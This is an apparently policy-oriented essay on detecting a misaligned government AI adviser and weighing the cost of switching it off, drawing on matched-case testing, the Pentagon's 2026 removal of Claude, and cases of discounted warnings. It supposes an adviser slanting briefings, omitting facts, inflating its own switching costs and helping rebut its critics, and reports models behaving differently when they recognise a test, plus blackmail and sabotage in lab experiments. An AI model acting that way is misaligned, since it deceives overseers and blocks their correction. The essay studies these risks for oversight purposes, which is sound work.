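Twenty cases a year is a high estimate for strategic decisions, since few governments face even ten similar border disputes in a year. The government would also have replaced the AI many times before it had enough cases to judge any one version. A slant of five percentage points could therefore go unnoticed for as long as the adviser was in use, even if officials kept perfect records. Routine work is easier to check, because an office that handles thousands of procurement bids a year could find a slant of that size within months.

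### Running an AI on matched cases

A tester can ask an AI adviser the same question a thousand times without it remembering the earlier attempts, which is impossible with a human adviser. She can take a past decision, write two versions that differ in a single fact, and give both to the adviser as often as she likes. In the border case, for example, the surveillance network could run on the adviser's own model in one version and on ordinary software with the same price and performance in the other. If the adviser recommends the network more often in the first version, it is favouring itself or systems like it.

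Matching also reduces the number of cases needed. If the model always gave the same answer to the same case, and the changed fact moved 5% of its answers in one direction, the tester would need about 155 pairs instead of 1,560 cases in each group. Real models are less consistent. If the two answers differed in 30% of pairs, mostly by chance but with the same net shift of 5 percentage points, the tester would need about 940 pairs, which is still a modest amount of computing for most organisations.

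*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) shows how such testing can be done on a large scale. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They changed which country was making the decision but kept the rest of the scenario the same, shuffled the order of the options, and asked eight models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

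In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The overall rate ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Actual use was rare, at under 2% for every model. Tests like these can show a model's leanings in more detail than any human adviser's record could.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks such a question once sees only one of the answers the model might give. She could ask five times and compare the answers, which would at least show her when the adviser's recommendation varies.

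### What matched cases can miss

A difference between two versions is evidence of a slant only if the changed fact should not have mattered. Jensen and colleagues point out that the gap between North Korea and the United States may be strategically appropriate, because countries have different nuclear policies. The models' explanations often cited those policies, such as China's commitment not to use nuclear weapons first. Testers therefore have to choose facts that ought to be irrelevant, such as which company supplies the software, and agree that they are irrelevant before seeing the results.

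The AI may also answer differently because it recognises a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3. Comparing two versions of a case would cancel out a shift that affected both equally, but the added sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 with it. A tester who announced the test would have measured priorities that the models did not otherwise show. Even without an announcement, a capable model may recognise a test from subtler clues. Copying the format of real working papers would make the test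 harder to recognise.

Counting recommendations will not catch every form of slant either. In the border briefing, the adviser might make no recommendation but still leave out the weather. A tester can check for this by giving the AI a file with ten facts in favour of each option, all about equally important, and counting how many for each option appear in its one-page summary. She can also count how often the AI writes "will" about one option and "may" about the other. This takes more work than comparing recommendations, because somebody has to judge whether the facts are equally important.

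The results apply only to the system tested. A department's adviser has its own instructions, documents and perhaps a memory of past conversations, any of which might change its advice. Jensen and colleagues recommend evaluating these configured systems separately from the underlying models. Touchent's results suggest that they should also be evaluated in every language the department uses. Testers would have to repeat these evaluations for each new model.

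Testers also have to guess which aims might slant the AI's advice. They could check a hundred, such as favouring a supplier, a country or a type of weapon, but at the usual threshold about five would look suspicious by chance. A threshold strict enough to prevent most of these false alarms would raise the number of cases needed to detect a 5-point slant from 1,560 to about 3,700 in each group, which an AI can still handle. Testers might think to check for slant in advice about the AI's own replacement, but they can't write matched cases for an aim that hasn't occurred to them.

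## Working out the cost of switching the adviser off

Tests for slant seldom give officials proof and are more likely to leave them with a suspicion, perhaps a one in ten chance that the adviser is favouring aims of its own. Whether that is enough to justify withdrawing the adviser depends on what the government would lose by doing so, as well as on the evidence.

### How dependence raises the cost

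Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this cost grows without anyone choosing it. Organisations start by letting AI write emails and handle routine administration. As the work speeds up, people need more AI to keep pace, and eventually AI systems run departments and supply chains that no human could manage. By then, staff have lost the skills needed to take the work back. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to a power grid, which a country cannot shut off without immense costs.

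In their view, removing AI from a military would endanger the nation, because a modern force without it would be outmatched. Leaders who came to distrust their AI would have to choose between two threats to national security. Humans would have handed over control themselves at every step, to save time or money, without the AI seizing anything.

The argument rests on incentives, not measurements. It is stronger for AI as a whole than for a single AI adviser, because a country can usually buy another model but has only one power grid. If governments followed the paper's own advice to put AI into command and control, they would lose more by switching it off, although the paper also calls for humans to keep meaningful control.

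Some Pentagon figures show how much the effort of replacing AI varies from job to job. If AI cuts the drafting of an annual report to Congress from 200 hours to five, as Emil Michael said, an office that owes ten such reports a year would need about 1,950 extra hours without it, or roughly one more employee. Targeting would be much harder to hand back to people, because about 20 people using Maven did the work of roughly 2,000 specialists, and no army can train that many in a month. But removing only Maven's language model would be less disruptive than losing the whole system.

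### How much suspicion justifies switching off

Suppose a misaligned adviser would cost the government *L* if it stayed in use, and switching it off would cost *C*. If *p* is the probability that the adviser is misaligned, keeping it has an expected cost of *pL*. Switching it off costs *C* whether or not the suspicion was right. Switching off therefore pays when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

With *L* at 100 and *C* at 1, a 1% suspicion is enough to justify switching the adviser off. If dependence raises *C* to 20, the government needs a 20% suspicion to justify it, even though the danger is the same. The last column below shows how strong the evidence must be for an official who starts with a 1% suspicion.

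| *C*, with *L* at 100 | Suspicion needed | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the adviser is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | No further evidence needed |
| 5 | 5% | 5 |
| 20 | 20% | 25 |
| 50 | 50% | 99 |

Suppose misaligned systems fail a certain test half the time and honest ones fail it 2% of the time, so a misaligned system is 25 times more likely to fail. One failure would then be more than enough reason to switch the adviser off at a cost of 5, just enough at a cost of 20, and not enough at a cost of 50.

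Delay can also change the right decision under this rule. If *C* starts at 1 and grows by 35% a year while *L* stays at 100, *C* reaches 20 after ten years. An official with a steady 10% suspicion would be right to switch the adviser off in any of the first seven years. During the eighth, that suspicion stops being enough to justify switching it off, although nothing about the adviser has changed.

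However, *L* would probably grow too. A government that relies on an adviser for more decisions has more to lose if the adviser is misaligned, and if *C* and *L* both double, the suspicion needed to justify switching it off stays the same. Dependence protects a misaligned adviser only where *C* grows faster than *L*. This is likely in logistics, where an outage is ruinous but the system has little influence on policy. The reverse may be true of a leader's daily briefing, because a few dozen people could write it by hand, while a slant in it could affect a war. Switching off the adviser with the most influence over policy may therefore do fairly little damage, provided that those people still work for the government.

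*L* is the hardest quantity to estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, some of the scientists feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. Under the rule, this means he treated that disaster as more than 300,000 times as bad as giving up the test. An official who thinks a misaligned adviser could permanently take control of the state away from humans might choose a similar ratio, and almost any suspicion would then be enough to justify switching the adviser off. An official who expects a few bad procurement decisions would choose a ratio closer to those in the table. Two officials could therefore agree on all the evidence about an adviser and still disagree about switching it off.

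### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Anthropic's Claude, a frontier model that Pentagon staff valued and had built into important systems. The case is the best real test of what a government loses by switching an AI adviser off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

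That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI made possible. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

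At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat made sense only if Claude was too valuable to lose. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting, but said he had many other vendors to choose from.

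Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. The war with Iran began the next day, and Claude stayed in use. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic later pointed out in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

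### When the six months began

Accounts of the case give different starting dates because the government acted in several steps. Hegseth's formal determination is dated 3 March, but Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received other papers on 4 March and the determination itself only on 19 March. The Pentagon announced on 5 March that the designation was "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026). Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces how the deadline then moved.

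| Date of order | What happened | Deadline for removing Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announced the ban and a six-month phase-out | 27 August |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set a 180-day limit | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies reissued the order with a new 180-day limit | 29 September |

The removal is best timed from 27 February, because Pentagon staff and contractors knew from then on that they would have to replace Claude. The binding deadline was the last one, 29 September. Davies's April memo was almost identical to her March one, but she no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk, perhaps because a judge had temporarily blocked one of Hegseth's two designations a week earlier.

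### Seven months of removal

Davies's order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. However, Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that units could apply to keep Claude for mission-critical work where "no viable alternative exists". The Pentagon had therefore accepted in advance that switching Claude off might sometimes do more harm than keeping it, even though it was calling the supplier a threat to national security. The number of exemptions Davies granted would show how often the Pentagon made that judgement.

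The Pentagon could not quickly change the models used in its operations in Iran. In mid-March its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations off Anthropic's products (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

Many users did not want to replace Claude. A Reuters report in Air Force Times described staff "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to automate their work. Developers would lose the AI agents they had built to search large amounts of data. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle. Some staff went back to Microsoft Excel for searches that Claude had handled. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

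In the same report, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Maven relied on prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

Even finding where Claude was in use took work. Software companies often build on one another's products, Breaking Defense explains, so a customer may not know that an application depends on Anthropic. The orders also moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May, seven weeks after Davies's second memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, asking them to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. More than half of the 180 days had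 passed when that letter went out, though some contractors had heard earlier.

According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on 10 September that "about 90%" of the transition was complete. He did not explain what the percentage measured. If it counted systems, the remaining tenth may have included the hardest ones. Reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude appeared on 5 October, 220 days after the ban and six days after the final deadline. 정 (2026), citing the BBC in the Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay beyond the original August target to the number of systems that contained Claude.

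Officials and the BBC's sources disagree about when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", which would mean by about July. The date matters because Maven was probably one of the hardest systems to change. If Michael is right, the Pentagon replaced the model in its main targeting software in four or five months, soon after a major air campaign. If Maven changed later, a system that commanders relied on in wartime may have kept using a banned model for most of the year.

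Either way, the whole removal took a little over seven months, well below Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months for an existing system. His estimate may have applied only to some systems, or the Pentagon may have shortened the certification. A shorter certification would have made the removal faster but left less time to test the replacement, which would be a new risk for a government worried about misalignment.

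Opinions of the replacements also varied. One contractor in the Air Force Times report called Claude the best model and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, according to Michael, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he had reason to describe the change favourably, but the models had also improved in the meantime. If he is even partly right, some of the loss users feared in March had disappeared by September.

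### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The government had argued that Anthropic might reach into Claude after delivery and sabotage it. It later backed away from that claim, conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The judge also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

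The federal appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, because it was unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Katsas was concerned about limits set by a supplier, but he assumed, as the dependence argument does, that a military can rely on AI so heavily that losing it is dangerous. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

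The California ruling treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose another AI vendor as undisputed, and the lawsuits were about the penalties the Pentagon imposed on Anthropic. An American department that suspects its adviser is misaligned can therefore stop using it without proving anything about the supplier, but it may need proof if it also wants to stop others from using it. The judge was unimpressed by the evidence for Anthropic's designation, a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials who intend to withdraw a system from other users should record their evidence before they act.

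### What the Claude case leaves untested

The resistance to removing Claude came from people who found it useful. The Pentagon never accused Claude of having aims of its own, and none of the officials, contractors or judges quoted here describes it as trying to keep its place. Anthropic did not obstruct the removal, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The episode supports part of the adviser claim, because a misaligned system that did equally good work would have had the same defenders without having to seek them.

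A misaligned adviser could also have made this harder. Officials facing such an order have to estimate how long the change will take, apply for exemptions and plan the replacement, and they might well use AI for all three. Suppose the true cost of switching off is 5 but the adviser reports it as 20. With *L* at 100, an official who trusts the report would wait until their suspicion reached 20%, when 5% was enough. Saunders's estimate shows that honest people can also overstate the time needed. An official would do better to get the estimate from staff who don't use the adviser and compare it with how long earlier replacements took.

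Removing Claude also did not reduce the Pentagon's reliance on AI. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI took over its work, and Maven kept gaining users. The seven months therefore show how hard it was to replace one model with another. Doing the same work without AI would have been far harder, and the Pentagon never tried it. Michael thought the department's mistake had been to depend on a single model, and his solution was to use several.

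Replacement works against a bad supplier or an unreliable model, but it fails if the successor has the same flaw. Let *R* be the cost of replacing the adviser and *s* the probability that the new model shares the old one's misaligned aims. Replacement then prevents the loss only in the remaining cases, so it pays when

*p* > *R*/[(1 − *s*)*L*].

Suppose *L* is 100, replacing the model costs 5, and doing without AI costs 20. The best choice depends heavily on *s*.

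| Chance that the successor shares the flaw | Replace the model if suspicion is | Do without AI if suspicion is |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Above 5% | Never |
| 50% | Between 10% and 30% | Above 30% |
| 90% | Never | Above 20% |

In the last row, replacing the adviser would be worthwhile only if the government thought it more than 50% likely to be misaligned, and at that point working without AI would be much better. A government that had kept no way of working without AI would have to choose between a misaligned adviser and a replacement that was probably misaligned too.

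Experiments suggest that *s* depends on the flaw. Blackmail was common among different developers' models in Anthropic's 2025 tests, so a ministry that replaced one of those models with another would often have gained little. The secret sabotage that Lynch and colleagues found was almost confined to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so replacing that model would probably have helped. A department can give each candidate replacement the test that its current model failed. A failure would show that switching to that candidate would not remove the problem, although a pass is weaker evidence that it would.

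### Withdrawing a model at short notice

The government can also order the supplier to withdraw a model. According to an October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were restored on 1 July.

A government that orders one company to withdraw a model avoids the search through thousands of offices and contractors that slowed the Pentagon. But the order also takes the model away from everyone else who uses it, so the total cost may be higher even though the government's own share is small. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days and affected only Anthropic's most advanced models. Users could wait or use other models without permanently rebuilding anything. The withdrawal is therefore good evidence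 that a government can remove a frontier model quickly, but weak evidence about the cost of keeping it off.

Officials in a crisis may not know what they can switch off or what would happen if they did. For *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the research organisation RAND ran four simulated meetings of the US National Security Council's principals, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. The 50 players included seven current or former senior government principals, along with government staff and policy analysts. They first learned that a cyberattack with no known culprit had hit vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

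In all four exercises, the players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected machines and infrastructure. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but did not know which those were. They also lacked a list of vulnerable infrastructure and were unsure how their emergency measures would affect the economy. Many of the machines belonged to private companies or came from abroad, so the government would have needed help from the firms that made and ran them. By the second half of the game, the rule's *p* was close to 1, but the players still could not decide with confidence because they did not know *C*.

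The players' preferred response also depended on who was behind the attack, so they looked for steps that would make sense whoever it was, such as isolating suspect data centres. Switching off an AI adviser similarly stops slanted advice whether the cause is a hidden aim, a dishonest supplier or an error in training, so an official can act before knowing the cause.

These were two-hour exercises without preparation, and they recorded the players' beliefs about the government's abilities rather than its real abilities. The scenario was also much harder than withdrawing an adviser, because the agents had spread through systems worldwide. An adviser normally runs under a contract on government-approved networks, where officials can revoke its access. But they can do that only where they know it is running, and the Pentagon had to ask its own contractors where Claude was running.

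## Checking whether warnings about the adviser would be heard

A government can know exactly where its AI adviser runs and what it would lose by removing the adviser, yet never become suspicious enough to act. A minister's suspicion would have to come mostly from other people's warnings, which could become less persuasive even if nobody censored them.

Suppose an analyst in a defence ministry notices that the adviser's last six briefings on border security all left out a fact that counted against AI surveillance. She sends the minister a memo. Her evidence is circumstantial, since six omissions could be carelessness. Two earlier memos about the adviser led to no action. She also argued against buying the system, so some colleagues see her as an opponent of progress. The minister forwards her memo to the office that runs the adviser, because that office understands the system best. But the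 office's budget and staff depend on keeping the adviser, and it asks the adviser to help draft the reply.

Each step can weaken a warning even if nobody acts in bad faith, and many organisations probably handle complaints about software in much the same way. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large this effect can be at each step.

### What one warning is worth

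Suppose the minister starts with a 5% suspicion that the adviser is misaligned. A warning like the analyst's appears in 80% of cases where the adviser is misaligned and in 20% of cases where it is sound. After one warning, her suspicion should be

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17.

Among 1,000 ministries in this position, 50 would have a misaligned adviser, and 40 of those would receive a warning. The 950 with sound advisers would receive another 190. About 83% of warnings would therefore be false alarms, even though each one should raise a minister's suspicion from 5% to about 17%. A minister who dismissed every warning would usually be right about the adviser. But dismissing them all would still be a bad policy if switching off the adviser did a tenth as much harm as a misaligned adviser would, because a 17% chance of misalignment would then be enough to justify switching it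 off.

Past false alarms justify some discount. If they convince the minister that sound advisers attract warnings 50% of the time, the next warning should raise her suspicion only to about 8%. But she should ask how people decided that the earlier memos were false alarms. Somebody may have compared the briefings with the original documents and found them fair, or people may have dismissed the memos without checking because no disaster followed. A slant that shifts a few budget decisions a year would cause no visible disaster, so the lack of one does not show that a memo was wrong.

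The minister can also sensibly discount critics who would have complained anyway. If there is an even chance that the analyst would have written the same memo about any AI system, the memo should raise the minister's suspicion only to about 7%. The same memo from someone who had argued for buying the adviser would justify the full 17%. But people who were enthusiastic about the system may also be the least inclined to check its briefings.

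### Two warnings from the same record

A second warning, from an auditor who worked from the original documents and never saw the analyst's memo, should raise the minister's suspicion to 46%. But suppose the auditor and the analyst both relied on the same summary of past briefings that the adviser had prepared. Any mistake in it that misled the analyst would probably mislead the auditor too. The table shows how much the two warnings together should raise the minister's suspicion if the second sometimes just repeats the first.

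| How often the second warning merely repeats the first | Suspicion after both |
|---|---|
| Never | 46% |
| Half the time | 24% |
| Nine times in ten | 18% |
| Always | 17% |

In the cases shown in the last two rows, a minister who gives the second warning little weight is reasoning correctly. She can learn more from the auditor only by sending him back to the original documents.

Shared records also weaken reassurance. Two independent reviewers who found nothing wrong should lower her suspicion from 5% to about 0.3%. But if both relied on the summary, and a misaligned adviser had kept anything alarming out of it, their finding would be no better evidence than a pass on a test that the adviser had recognised as a test.

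### Who judges the complaint and who answers it

The office that runs the adviser may agree with the minister about the evidence and still reach a different decision. Still assuming that switching off does a tenth as much harm as a misaligned adviser, the government should switch the adviser off if it thinks the chance of misalignment is above 10%. The office would lose its main programme, so it might honestly judge the harm of switching off to be three times as great, which would raise its threshold to 30%. One warning would then be enough to persuade the government as a whole but not the office. Two independent warnings would persuade both, but two warnings based on the same summary would probably not persuade the office.

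The reply to a complaint can do more damage than the choice of judge. Suppose that, before AI, offices could write a convincing reply to 90% of unfounded complaints but only 30% of well-founded ones. A convincing reply should then have lowered the minister's suspicion from 17% to about 7%. If an AI adviser can help write a convincing reply to 90% of complaints of either kind, a convincing reply is not evidence either way, and her suspicion should stay at 17%. A minister who still trusted convincing replies as much as before would let her suspicion fall below the 10% threshold and keep the adviser.

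The adviser could offer an innocent explanation for each of the six omissions, at whatever length the office wanted, without attacking the analyst or inventing anything. A sound adviser would do the same if asked. The analyst has only two pages, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders came from volume.

No public case shows an AI system discrediting its critics this way. The evidence on whether institutions lose warnings comes from disputes between humans.

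### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Their main evidence was that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

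The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed. It wrote that the activities the agencies had detected did not "add up to a compelling case", and that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. Iraq was buying very large numbers of them and making unusually little effort to hide it. Experts at the Department of Energy agreed about the tubes but thought other evidence showed the programme was under way.

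After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991, and that the tubes were most likely for rockets. *Case Study* (2005), by a presidential commission, describes what had gone wrong. INR had been closer to the truth than the other agencies, though it too had believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to rebuild the programme.

The estimate published INR's dissent at the end of the key judgments and directed readers to it in the opening paragraph. Mother Jones reports that a summary written for President George W. Bush also mentioned the State and Energy departments' doubts. Three months later, he cited the tubes in his State of the Union address as evidence that Iraq was seeking a nuclear weapon.

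The dissent became harder to see as officials produced other versions of the material. A week before Congress voted on the war, the CIA released a public version of the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the two texts. The public version dropped the words "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. It also left out the table of confidence levels and replaced the dissents with phrases such as "most analysts believe". Readers could tell that somebody disagreed, but not that whole agencies did, including the government's main experts on nuclear technology.

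Prados points out in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft of the public paper existed in July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate, so the paper may not have started as a summary. INR had also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, some later reports, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's declaration about its weapons, omitted that dissent.

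The case shows several parts of the mechanism at work among humans. The evidence was circumstantial, and the experts disagreed. The Energy Department's nuclear specialists thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, while the Army's conventional weapons specialists thought they were poor material for rockets. Each group doubted the use it knew best, so a leader who tried to follow the experts could have reached either conclusion.

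The CIA also argued for one side of the disagreement when it told senior policymakers about it. *Case Study* recounts that the agency acknowledged that others thought the tubes were for rockets, but suggested that this was probably an Iraqi "cover story". An adviser that helped answer its own critics would be in a similar position. The commission also found a version of the shared-record problem in the president's daily reports, where items on the same topic seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from one source.

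Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. Analysts were afraid of repeating that mistake and began to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons. This worked against the dissenters, because INR was doubting an alarm when other analysts feared missing one. The adviser claim concerns the opposite situation, in which someone warning about an AI adviser would be raising an alarm, perhaps after several that had come to nothing.

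These accounts don't suggest that other agencies dismissed INR as an opponent of progress. The accounts also disagree on whether people who wanted a particular answer influenced the analysis. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts, but Democrats on the Senate panel that had investigated earlier argued that the administration had politicised the process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*.

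### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Most of the warnings about AI in 2026 came from people who worked on it. The disputes over them concern companies, not government advisers, and any discrediting was done by humans. They are still useful here because the people who heard the warnings often had something to lose by believing them.

On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had done.

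The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

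Both accounts could be partly true. Anyone who helps an outside evaluator will handle sensitive information, so the same conversation could involve both a real breach of the rules and a real safety concern. To decide between the accounts, an investigator would need the text of the policy, the material the researchers shared, and evidence of how the company treated other staff who had shared similar material. OpenAI's public statement is weak evidence, since a company would probably say much the same whichever account was true.

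The researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. This could happen whichever account is true, because colleagues cannot tell which conversations are safe. If fear halved the chance that the minister gets a warning, whether the adviser is misaligned or sound, a warning that did arrive would still be as strong evidence as before. But silence would then lower her suspicion from 5% to only 3.4%, instead of 1.3%.

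### Warnings that people did hear

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September went very differently. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on leaving that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on them, though he did not call it fake. Coxon also thought that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

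The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The two men had worked at the same company and probably knew much of the same evidence, so Hubinger's agreement was weaker support than an independent warning would have been. But it made Coxon much harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee.

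*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed. Coxon's resignation went viral, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to do so, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier in the month, but on 29 September he signed a voluntary safety accord with leading AI executives. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

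This is the best recent evidence that institutions do not always dismiss such warnings. It is hard to say how much Coxon's warning contributed, because that month companies also disclosed new cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems, including government websites. A break-in leaves evidence that outsiders can examine, but a warning about slanted advice might have to succeed without any such incident.

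David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The complaint is more worrying for governments because officials outside a company depend heavily on reports like those he oversaw.

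On 18 November critics released a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so it is hard to dismiss them all as opponents of progress. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures, but these are not 1,000 independent warnings, because most of the signers were probably judging the same public record.

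California's lawsuit against OpenAI could produce new evidence, because a court, unlike a former employee, can order a company to hand over internal documents. On 16 November the state alleged that the July break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegation is unproven.

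### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that these laws helped little with the dangers AI researchers feared, because those dangers were not yet illegal. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

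Even a law that covers the right subject can be hard to use. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining employees notice this.

California's AI safety law protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Federal proposals were still before Congress in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged legislators to expand them.

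The same gap would affect reports of slanted advice. A briefing that leaves out an inconvenient fact usually breaks no law, so an employee who reports the omission may not count as a whistleblower. Protection for staff at AI companies also doesn't automatically cover the ministry's analyst, who is more likely to notice the omission because she knows the subject and can read the original documents. A legislator could ask whether a bill protects both the company employee and the analyst, and whether it covers reasonable concerns about risk as well as reports of crimes.

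### When no warnings arrive

A government with few recorded AI failures may be running its systems well, or it may be failing to notice when they go wrong. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) looked for signs of unnoticed failures in ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. It compared a United Nations index of online government services with a public database of AI incidents. A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the country would have any recorded AI incident the following year.

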